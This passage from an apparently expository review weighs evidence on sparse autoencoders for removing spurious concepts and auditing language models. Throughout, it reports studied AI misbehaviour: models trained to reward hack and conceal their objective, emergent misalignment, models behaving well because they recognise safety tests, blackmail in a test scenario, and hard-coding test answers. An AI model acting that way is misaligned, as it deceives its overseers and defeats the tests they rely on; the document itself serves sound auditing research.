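Dugan and colleagues checked whether the detectors used the cues described by having a language model rewrite reviews to remove one cue at a time. The changes in the detectors' scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.81 with the importance assigned to each latent. But in an informal check of some of the descriptions, about half matched their latents almost perfectly and the rest were too broad.

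The SAE gives an informative list of cues, but there may be other ways to get one. A much simpler classifier that counts punctuation, parts of speech and similar features was also nearly perfect on the peer reviews, and anyone can read its weights directly. Dugan and colleagues used it as a baseline for accuracy, not for finding faults.

They also questioned whether formatting cues are spurious, as Kantamneni and colleagues had assumed the final full stops were. If AI systems consistently use a certain format in all their writing, that format is a good cue for a detector. The double colons would be a poor cue if they came from one model's response to one prompt. The people responsible for a detector can judge whether its cues are reliable only if they know what those cues are, so a readable list is valuable even when it doesn't make the detector more accurate.

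A third answer is that DeepMind's comparison of probes for detecting harmful requests understates how useful SAEs were, and Smith and colleagues agree. The dense probe beat the SAE probes after the team had used SAEs to clean the training data. Without the cleaning, the dense probe would presumably have learned some of the spurious cues and done worse on new jailbreaks. But the SAE probes were trained on the cleaned data too, and nobody knows how much each kind of probe gained from it. The argument supports using an SAE to inspect the data and a dense probe to detect harmful requests, but it gives no reason to think that the SAE probes would have beaten the dense probe on the original data.

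*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether such findings help people. The researchers examined thousands of games from the training of a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. One latent showed that the model had begun to send duplicate messages, each of which earned a small reward. While investigating this by hand, the researchers found that the model was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Simple text matching confirmed both trends, so counting the duplicates did not require an SAE once someone knew about them.

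They then showed 32 volunteers pairs of excerpts and asked which came from later in training, with or without a hypothesis to guide them. Accuracy rose with 7 of 12 hypotheses based on groups of related SAE latents, but with only 1 of 6 from a language model that had summarised the games. Some hypotheses lowered accuracy, including one about diplomacy in foreign languages that lowered it by 28 percentage points. Three developers of the game environment had earlier rated the language model's hypotheses as slightly more helpful than the SAE's, so such ratings are evidently a poor guide to whether a hypothesis improves accuracy.

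This result favours SAEs, but each hypothesis received only about 15 responses, and the short excerpts put the language model's broader hypotheses at a disadvantage. The volunteers were also recognising changes that someone else had found, so the study doesn't show how quickly a person with an SAE would find a fault.

Marks wasn't sure interpretability was useful for discovering spurious correlations. He was more impressed that it could remove a spurious correlation people already knew about.

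## Removing an unwanted concept without labels for it

Marks attributed about 35% of interpretability's value to unforeseen problems. He saw most of the rest in cases where people know which concept a model should ignore but have no data that would train it to do so. One of his examples is a model that answers factual questions. It might report what it believes or what it thinks the person asking believes. These two policies give different answers only where people are wrong, and the people who label the data will label those cases wrongly.

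### Two classifiers with the same answers

Marks had already stated this problem precisely in a 2024 post, *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers satisfy $C_1(x)=C_2(x)$ for every input $x$ in the available data, but one of them computes its answers in an unintended way and will make mistakes on other inputs. Researchers must find out which one it is. They may look at the classifiers' internal states, but they may not use any labelled example on which the two disagree. In the harder version, they also have no unlabelled examples from the task on which the two disagree, though they can still use general text such as the model's pretraining data.

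An invented example shows why more data of the same kind cannot help. Let $p$ be 1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor, let $g$ be 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and suppose a classifier computes

$$\text{score}=a\,p+b\,g$$

where a positive score means "nurse". If every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man, then $p=g$ throughout. A classifier with $a=1$ and $b=0$ gives exactly the same scores as one with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.8$. A male nurse gets 1 from the first and −0.6 from the second, which takes him for a professor. But if someone can find the part of the second classifier that computes $g$ and switch it off, his score becomes 0.2, which is correct.

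### Gender and profession in Bias in Bios

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, set up this situation with Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then tested it on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the person's profession only 61.9% of the time, so it had mostly learned to recognise gender.

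Their method for repairing it is called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. They first estimated how much each SAE latent contributed to the classifier's success on the training data. If $m$ is the classifier's loss on a text $x$, the effect of latent $i$ is

$$m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x)$$

which is the amount by which the loss changes when the latent is set to zero. Computing this exactly would take a separate run for every latent, so they approximated it from gradients. This gave them 67 latents with a large effect.

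A person then read the texts that most activated each latent and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. The team set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same male professors and female nurses with those latents still at zero.

These are the results on the balanced set, in percent. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

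| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

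With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier that had seen the balanced data. The 55 latents that the person chose by reading gave the same overall accuracy as 55 chosen for their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, and a better result for the worst group. The team gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because hardly any of them were interpretable. Marks considered this kind of experiment a fair test of SAEs.

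Concept bottleneck probing is the strongest baseline here that follows the same rules. It compares a text's activation with a list of concept vectors and trains a classifier on the similarities alone. Marks knew of no other technique that could work without labelled data that separates gender from profession.

A commenter on Marks's 2024 post doubted that SHIFT had really done without examples of male nurses and female professors, because the team had interpreted the latents by reading passages from the Pile, which presumably mentions both. Marks replied that the training biographies alone would have been about as informative, because anyone can notice that a latent is active only on female pronouns. Those biographies could not strictly rule out a latent for female pronouns that refer to nurses, but he thought that "a bit of a crazy hypothesis". He accepted that such hypotheses might be harder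 to dismiss for larger models and subtler behaviours.

### Deleting the gendered words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* got the same result with a much simpler method. It deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies and trained an ordinary linear probe on what was left. The training set still contained only male professors and female nurses. At layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining.

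The same approach reached only 86.5% at layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used. If the researchers preferred layer 1 because it scored better on the balanced set, they relied on information that SHIFT did not use. But the task hardly seems to need a language model. A probe they trained on a different model's embeddings scored 92.7%, and embeddings are just the numbers that stand for each token before the model has processed any context.

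They also tested which of SHIFT's 55 latents accounted for its success. Ten came from the SAE for the embeddings, so they could respond only to individual tokens. Switching off just those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the result of switching off all 55 without retraining. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from suppressing particular words.

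The researchers blamed the data set rather than the method. Because deleting words can also pass the test, it does not show whether SHIFT could remove a concept that has no telltale words. Two other studies report improvements on the same task, so they don't settle this either. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes SAEs specialised for rare concepts that raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining, but it used the balanced set to choose the latents. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a faster way to find the relevant latents, with accuracy similar to SHIFT's or slightly better.

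Marks accepted the criticism. He said the task was easier than he had expected, which made him less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated correlation. He did not want to argue that SHIFT would work on other tasks where word deletion would obviously fail, because SHIFT might have worked here only by effectively deleting words. The result with the other 45 latents is some evidence against that, since 84% is far above the original 61.9%. But a latent in a later layer can respond to pronouns too, and Marks thought there was only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

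Marks still thought the conceptual argument stood, because interpretability could in principle solve a problem that almost no other technique has a chance of solving. This is a fair point, but word deletion also works without the missing labels. It requires only someone who knows what the unwanted concept is, which Marks's argument already assumes.

### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to a whole language model. Researchers find directions for an unwanted concept and remove them from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn its new task without them. The directions can come from an SAE or from principal component analysis (PCA), an old statistical method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Marks, Nanda and Rajamanoharan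 all co-authored the paper, despite the disagreement about SAEs.

A standard test uses emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The aim is for the model to learn the narrow behaviour without the broader change. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both CAFT and its own method, GRASP, on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The first column of results leaves out incoherent answers.

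| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code (the trained task) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with SAE latents | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Although the problem was chosen to suit interpretability, PCA, a simple alternative to the SAE, removed most of the misalignment, while the SAE removed less than half. The SAE preserved slightly more of the task performance, but removing the misalignment was the main goal.

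GRASP uses neither an SAE nor labels for the unwanted concept. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single direction in the change to each weight matrix, described by two unit vectors $u$ and $v$. It then starts again from the original model and removes that direction from every gradient $G$:

$$G\leftarrow G-(u^\top G\,v)\,u v^\top$$

The model keeps what it already had along that direction but cannot easily learn to rely on it more. This works if the unwanted trait dominates the change, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think likely when every training example shares the trait and the task itself is varied. It does not help if the wanted and unwanted concepts contribute equally to the change. The comparison seems to use CAFT's published figures, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

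SAEs did better in a method by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They compared a normal Llama-3.1-8B model with a misaligned version and looked for latents that had changed. They kept those that could make the normal model misbehave when amplified and make the misaligned one behave better when suppressed. For the latents that rise with misalignment, fine-tuning then adds a penalty

$$\lambda\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k-z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

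where $z_k$ is the latent's value in the model under training and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its value in the original. A latent that rises from 1.0 to 1.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, while one that falls to 0.7 adds nothing. Latents that fall with misalignment get the opposite penalty.

The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data, including false financial and health advice. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the latents using financial advice alone, and the same latents worked for the other subjects. They report a better trade-off than several alternatives, including a penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to the original's. But misalignment returned when they trained for longer, apparently through other latents or layers that the penalty didn't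 cover.

This is good evidence that SAE latents can be useful during training, but weaker evidence for Marks's argument. To choose the latents, Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed a model that already misbehaved and 44 prompts that revealed the misbehavior. Someone facing the problem Marks describes would have no such prompts, so they could use this method only if latents found in one setting also worked in another, as they did here between kinds of bad advice.

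When latents are switched off may matter as much as which ones are switched off. In a small experiment in *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), switching off four latents while the model generated text left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, but fine-tuning with the identified latents off reduced it to 0%. SHIFT also improved when the classifier could adjust to the missing latents.

### Whether the data are really missing

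In the thread where Marks set out his argument, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind asked whether the problem would arise in practice. He didn't expect it to if people put significant effort into creating the data, which he thought was a fair condition because they would presumably put significant effort into interpretability as well. Nobody had answered him in the thread by July 2026.

Shah is clearly right about Bias in Bios, where the missing data, such as biographies of male nurses, are easy to find and were missing only because Marks and colleagues had left them out. He is probably right about many practical cases too. If all the scans of sick patients come from one hospital and all the scans of healthy patients from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital, but someone can collect the missing scans. Using an SAE may still take less work than collecting data if one already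 exists for the model.

The objection is weaker for a model that says what people believe rather than what is true. Experts could label questions that lay people get wrong, which would separate the truth from lay opinion. But nobody can label the questions that experts get wrong, and a classifier trained on lay mistakes might not generalize to expert ones.

This is also where SHIFT looks weakest. Marks wrote in 2024 that he expected the step in which a person judges the latents to "completely fail" on this example. A latent for "true" and a latent for "true according to smart humans" would activate on the same kind of text, so telling them apart by reading those texts would be as hard as the original problem. He hoped that researchers could learn to interpret latents by their role in the model's computation instead.

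Marks also looked for problems where the unwanted concept would be easier to recognise. His best candidate was measurement tampering. Suppose a classifier is meant to judge whether a diamond is still in a vault, but has learned to judge whether the cameras show a diamond. The two judgements agree until someone tampers with the cameras. A latent for cameras should be easy to identify, and a judgement about the diamond itself need not depend on it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already built a benchmark for this problem, and Marks wanted interpretability researchers to beat the best results on it. He worried that if they couldn't do that with their tools, they would struggle to make the tools useful elsewhere.

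The researchers who tried word deletion also wanted tests of this sort. They knew of no work that used SAEs to separate concepts that matter for safety, such as flattery and correctness in a reward model. They suggested using SHIFT to improve an existing probe for deception, which would be hard to do by deleting words.

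## What sparse autoencoders contributed to published model audits

Model audits come close to the tests Marks was looking for. An auditor searches a model for undesired behaviour or aims, often without knowing what they are and so without labelled examples to train a probe on. Several published audits since March 2025 have used SAEs. How much the SAEs added depends on what the auditors could have found without them.

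### A model trained to hide its objective

In March 2025 Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which treated an audit as a game. One group trained a model to reward hack, or earn high scores in training by exploiting errors in the scoring, and auditors who did not know the flaw tried to find it. The first group also trained the model not to reveal the flaw when questioned. Three of the four teams of auditors found the flaw, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

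Some of the teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, some latents were active when the model was considering its objective, even if the user had asked something harmless. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for this kind of discovery, where a researcher notices an odd latent.

Auditors could also look for the model's hidden objective without SAEs. One method, which requires no access to activations, is to have the chat model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The model had learned to keep its objective out of its answers, but it sometimes revealed the objective when writing as the user, according to a quote in VentureBeat.

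Another method is semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning instead of their exact words. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, names both interpretability tools and semantic search as key to winning this game. Marks and the others had taught the model its objective partly through documents that described it, which a search could find. A flaw that comes from thousands of individually harmless-looking examples might be harder to find this way. Semantic search also needs the training data, which a company has for its own models. Outsiders who study an openly released model often have only the model, so an SAE may be more practical for them.

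The auditing game had four teams, too few to measure how much any one tool helped. Auditors differ in skill, and as Anthropic points out, nobody can replay the game after learning the answer. The game is good evidence that SAEs can help people find a hidden objective, but it doesn't show that the successful teams would have failed without them.

### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Three months later, researchers at OpenAI used an SAE to explain a behaviour they already knew about. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. This caused emergent misalignment. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly could rob a bank.

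To find out what had changed inside the model, they ran it on 44 prompts that tend to bring out such answers, before and after the fine-tuning. For each of the SAE's 2.1 million latents they computed

$$\Delta_i=\bar f_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the latent's average value on the prompts. They took the 1,000 latents that had risen most, amplified each of them in the original GPT-4o, and kept the ten that made it misbehave most without making it incoherent.

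The strongest of the ten latents, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was mainly active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and also on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Amplifying it made the original model malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The increase in its activation also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several of the other latents concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject strengthened the characters who would give it, who also behave badly in other ways.

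Anna Soligo and others found part of this with a simpler method at about the same time. They computed a difference-in-means direction from misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues also found a clue in plain text. When they rewarded versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or bad advice, the models sometimes mentioned a persona such as "bad boy" in their written reasoning.

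The SAE divided the change into several directions and supplied texts that helped explain them. Amplifying the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while amplifying a latent for satire did produce factual errors. Compared with models trained on subtly bad advice, models trained on obviously bad advice had more activity in a latent for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. Soligo and others could also find separate directions for specific kinds of misbehaviour, but they had to choose the kinds first.

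Wang and colleagues wrote that they made progress faster with the SAE than with simpler ways of working with activations, though they did not measure the difference. They also explained that the case was easy because the misbehaviour was known, prompts that elicited it already existed, and a short fine-tuning run on narrow data had probably made the misaligned latents among those that changed most.

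They tried a more realistic version, ranking the latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor who didn't know what was wrong could read 100 descriptions and might well notice those four. But the auditor would still need prompts that bring out the misbehaviour to test whether the latents caused it.

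Their most promising result for auditing was a possible early warning. They mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and fine-tuned a model on each mixture. Their tests detected misbehaviour once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona latent became substantially more active at only 5%. It's unclear whether the increase at 5% indicated a real problem, since those models passed the tests. In a separate experiment, a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also passed the main test, and the latent was again more active than in a comparison model. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive. This suggests the latent can reveal problems that a standard test misses, although a direction like Soligo's might do so too.

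The first study looked only at latents that had risen. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later examined those that had fallen most and found several that could restore good behaviour when reactivated. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore starts with the 200 largest rises and the 200 largest falls for each subject, then selects latents by hand, giving priority to those whose descriptions mention such things as jailbreaks, deception and sarcasm. This is reasonable for a study meant to use persona latents, but it provides little independent confirmation that these latents are the important ones, because the selection favours what earlier studies had found.

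### Signs that a model suspects a test

Companies publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, includes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The main question was whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

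Anthropic trained an SAE on a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and used it to compare an early version with the final one. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, latents for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those whose activation rose most. A latent for "fake or suspicious content" rose most of all on two of the test sets. On one of these, Anthropic measured the latents only on the prompts, so the rise could not simply reflect suspicion the model had already stated.

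The ranking alone did not identify the important latents. For the same set of prompts, the top ten also included latents for word fragments, colons in data files and JavaScript code. Anthropic's staff had to decide which changes were worth pursuing, and they wrote their own labels for the latents that interested them. They had a reason to look for suspicion, because the model's output already included more statements that it was being tested.

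The staff then tried to suppress the model's suspicion. Without any intervention, the model voiced suspicion on over 80% of 100 test prompts and misbehaved on none. They suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten came from SAE latents, and the other four were differences in activation between contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

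All 14 interventions made the model voice suspicion less often. Some also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of cases. Suppressing ten random latents caused no misbehaviour, so the effect did not come from simply disturbing the model. The effect also varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to at most a few cases in 50 in a set of scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the original 100 prompts, somewhat more often than the newer model did with its suspicion suppressed.

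This is probably the most useful thing an SAE has contributed to a published audit, since it gave reason to doubt the company's own safety tests. But the contrasting prompts led to the same conclusion. In longer test conversations, both the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content and the difference between the fictional and real prompts increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. Anthropic did not scale the two kinds of direction to the same length, so the experiment doesn't show which kind works better.

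A third method needed neither an SAE nor activations. Language models give every possible next token a score, called a logit. If $t$ is the new model's score for a token and $p$ an older model's, Anthropic generated text using

$$t+\alpha\,(t-p)$$

With $\alpha=1$, a token that scored 1.0 in the old model and 2.0 in the new one gets 3.0, which exaggerates the change. The exaggerated model's answers expressed suspicion more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and often earlier. This confirmed that training had made the model more suspicious, but it could not show the effect of removing the suspicion.

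The audit had two other weaknesses. The main latents predicted only a small part of the variation in whether an earlier version of the model misbehaved. Anthropic also found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, though it rightly said that this did not rule out deception, since a dictionary can lack latents for some concepts.

### From one investigation to routine monitoring

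Anthropic continued to use SAEs in 2026. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the practical tools for investigating the model: SAE latents, attribution graphs (which trace influence between latents) and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language.

Anthropic used SAEs to help monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the model's system card, describes a system that regularly sampled transcripts from training and checked them with latents for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and awareness of being tested. According to the companion page *White-Box Interpretability*, the SAE dictionary also had latents for "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic may save work by using latents it already has, but the system's existence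 doesn't show that it catches more than trained probes would.

SAEs' contribution to some of the later findings is less clear. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user and that its internal states indicated it knew the actions were wrong. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, though this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. Anthropic was using several interpretability tools by then, so these results are stronger evidence for examining models' internals than for SAEs in particular.

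The same is true of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behaviour. The judge gave high scores to 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the system card gives little information about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given at least a rough answer.

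An auditor running such experiments has to choose the right latents, and Anthropic showed in May 2026 that the usual descriptions of latents can be a poor guide. Its researchers amplified several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 during a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. The latents were activated by similar texts and promoted similar words, but only one made the model resort to blackmail. That one was connected to later latents about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to latents about discussing it.

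The researchers also collected ten groups of similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a question when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents by how likely they were to have this effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 with the activating texts alone, 0.446 with the promoted words added, and 0.355 with the connections to later latents added as well. The test was small, and it was deliberately hard because the latents in each group looked alike, but it suggests that auditors should check what a latent does before they rely on its name.

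### Repeating an audit with agents

Measuring how often a tool helps takes many audits, so researchers replaced human auditors with AI agents, which can repeat the same investigation without remembering the answer. Anthropic had an agent play the hidden-objective game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model.

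The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Extra attempts alone would be expected to give about the same rate, since four independent attempts at 13% include at least one success in $1-0.87^4$, or 43%, of cases, although someone still has to recognise the correct answer. Anthropic had also developed the agent on the same game it used for testing, so the agent may succeed less often on other models.

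*AuditBench* is a much broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

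These are the success rates over all 56 models for some of the tools. The agent could always chat with the model as well.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User's messages with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

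In the three best methods, a second language model writes many varied prompts. The audited model then continues a plain text, writes the user's side of a conversation, or completes an answer after the tool supplies the first words. None of the three methods uses activations. SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model.

SAEs had one clear success, with a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. When the agent could only chat with the model, it identified the behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts. With the SAE, the agent noticed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and identified the behaviour in 8 attempts. But activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the prompting tools to 15. The SAE result would have looked impressive if it had been published without these comparisons. Across the whole benchmark of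 896 attempts per tool, seven additional successes amount to less than one percentage point.

In another case, the SAE produced a good clue that the agent failed to use. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have done better. However, the agent also failed to use good clues from other tools, and an auditor needs a tool whose evidence points clearly enough to the fault.

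These results are hard to dismiss as the work of people hostile to SAEs. Marks and Ewart both worked on the paper, and Ewart also co-wrote the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The team tried to make the tool work, using 12 of the models to develop it and having a language model filter out tokens where the active latents did not fit together. The models should also have been fairly easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave readable traces in the activations.

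However, the result applies to only one way of using an SAE. The tool listed the most active latents on 50 general prompts, so it could easily miss behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. It did not compare the model with the original Llama, although that kind of comparison produced the main findings at OpenAI and in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The SAE came from Goodfire's public release, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the company had removed many harmful latents from it. *AuditBench* is therefore strong evidence against expecting an agent to do better when given a list of active latents, but weaker evidence against comparing latents before and after training.

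### Ranking a planted objective

In July 2026, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, proposed comparing a model with several others at once. They train one dictionary on the activations of four reference models and call it an atlas. For a new model, they fit a linear map $D$ from the atlas's latents $z$ to the new model's activations $h$, and compute what the atlas cannot rebuild:

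$$r=h-Dz$$

They then train a small SAE on $r$ alone. The subtraction should remove most of the ordinary grammar and common subjects, leaving more latents for anything peculiar to the new model.

To test this, they planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's account of the planets, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the latents by how much more active each was on transcripts that showed the objective than on ordinary ones. With the atlas, a latent for the planted objective ranked first. On Mistral, where they also tested other dictionaries, the best latent for the objective ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models together.

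The atlas clearly gave the best ranking, but the ordinary SAE did not do badly, since an auditor can easily read a dozen descriptions. The atlas's top latents were no better at separating the two kinds of transcript. The median latent among its top six was 8.5 times as active on transcripts with the objective, compared with 9.7 times for the SAE and 10.7 for the crosscoder. The atlas's larger advantage was that it needed far less data for each new audit. It used about 53,000 tokens for the linear map and 360 transcripts, while each of the other dictionaries needed 400 million tokens. These figures exclude training the atlas itself, which auditors can reuse for many models.

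None of these rankings shows that a dictionary would have found the objective in a blind audit. The method needs transcripts in which the objective is visible, and the models with a planted objective expressed it on every test prompt. Anyone who read a few answers recommending "Lunaria Mousse" would have noticed the problem. Wu and Che compared their atlas only with other dictionaries, so the study helps in choosing between kinds of SAE but gives no reason to prefer an SAE to reading the transcripts.

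### How far the successes answer the benchmarks

The audits show that SAEs have some practical use, which Smith and colleagues never denied. But the audits do little to weaken the critics' main finding, because where a comparison was possible, simpler methods either led to the same conclusion or performed better.

Successes are also more likely to be published than failures, because a team that searches a dictionary and finds nothing has little to report. We therefore can't tell from a handful of good cases whether SAEs usually help or only occasionally do. OpenAI and Anthropic had both invested heavily in SAEs, and Dupré la Tour had worked on the SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. This gives them a motive to look for successes, but also better SAEs than most people have, trained on their own models and sometimes on the model they are auditing. Public benchmarks may therefore underestimate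 how useful SAEs are to the companies that build the models.

The successes at both companies may come as much from comparing two versions of a model as from the SAE. Soligo's direction comes from comparing average activations, and Anthropic's exaggerated logits come from comparing two models' outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Julian Minder and others, in which an agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training data much better than agents that could only prompt the model. A fair test of the SAE's contribution would give one agent the changes in latents and another the raw changes in activations, and have both look for flaws neither knows about.

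## Whether other unsupervised methods can do the same work

Peng and colleagues defended SAEs by arguing that nobody can train a probe for a concept that nobody has named. This rules out ordinary probes, but other methods also work without labels. Kempf and colleagues had already found one, a language model that reads the texts. Two more methods made progress in 2026, and these look inside the model, as SAEs do. One describes activations in ordinary language, and the other uses individual neurons, which many researchers had abandoned for SAEs.

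### Putting activations into words

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's list of latents with a piece of text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a token, and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation and $z$ the text, training minimises the average of

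$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes a description more likely the better the reconstruction it leads to. Nobody tells it what the activation means.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. A penalty then kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of these summaries. So NLAs begin with some supervision, and the team acknowledges that Claude's guesses may bias them. After this first stage, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance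 in the activations. Joint training raised that to 60 to 80%.

The best example of a discovery comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In a conversation where the user mentioned vodka, the NLA explanations referred to Russian before that mention and long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. They doubted that anyone using a supervised method would have thought to ask the right question.

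They also used the text to change the model's behaviour. When the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the explanation to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the explanation, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

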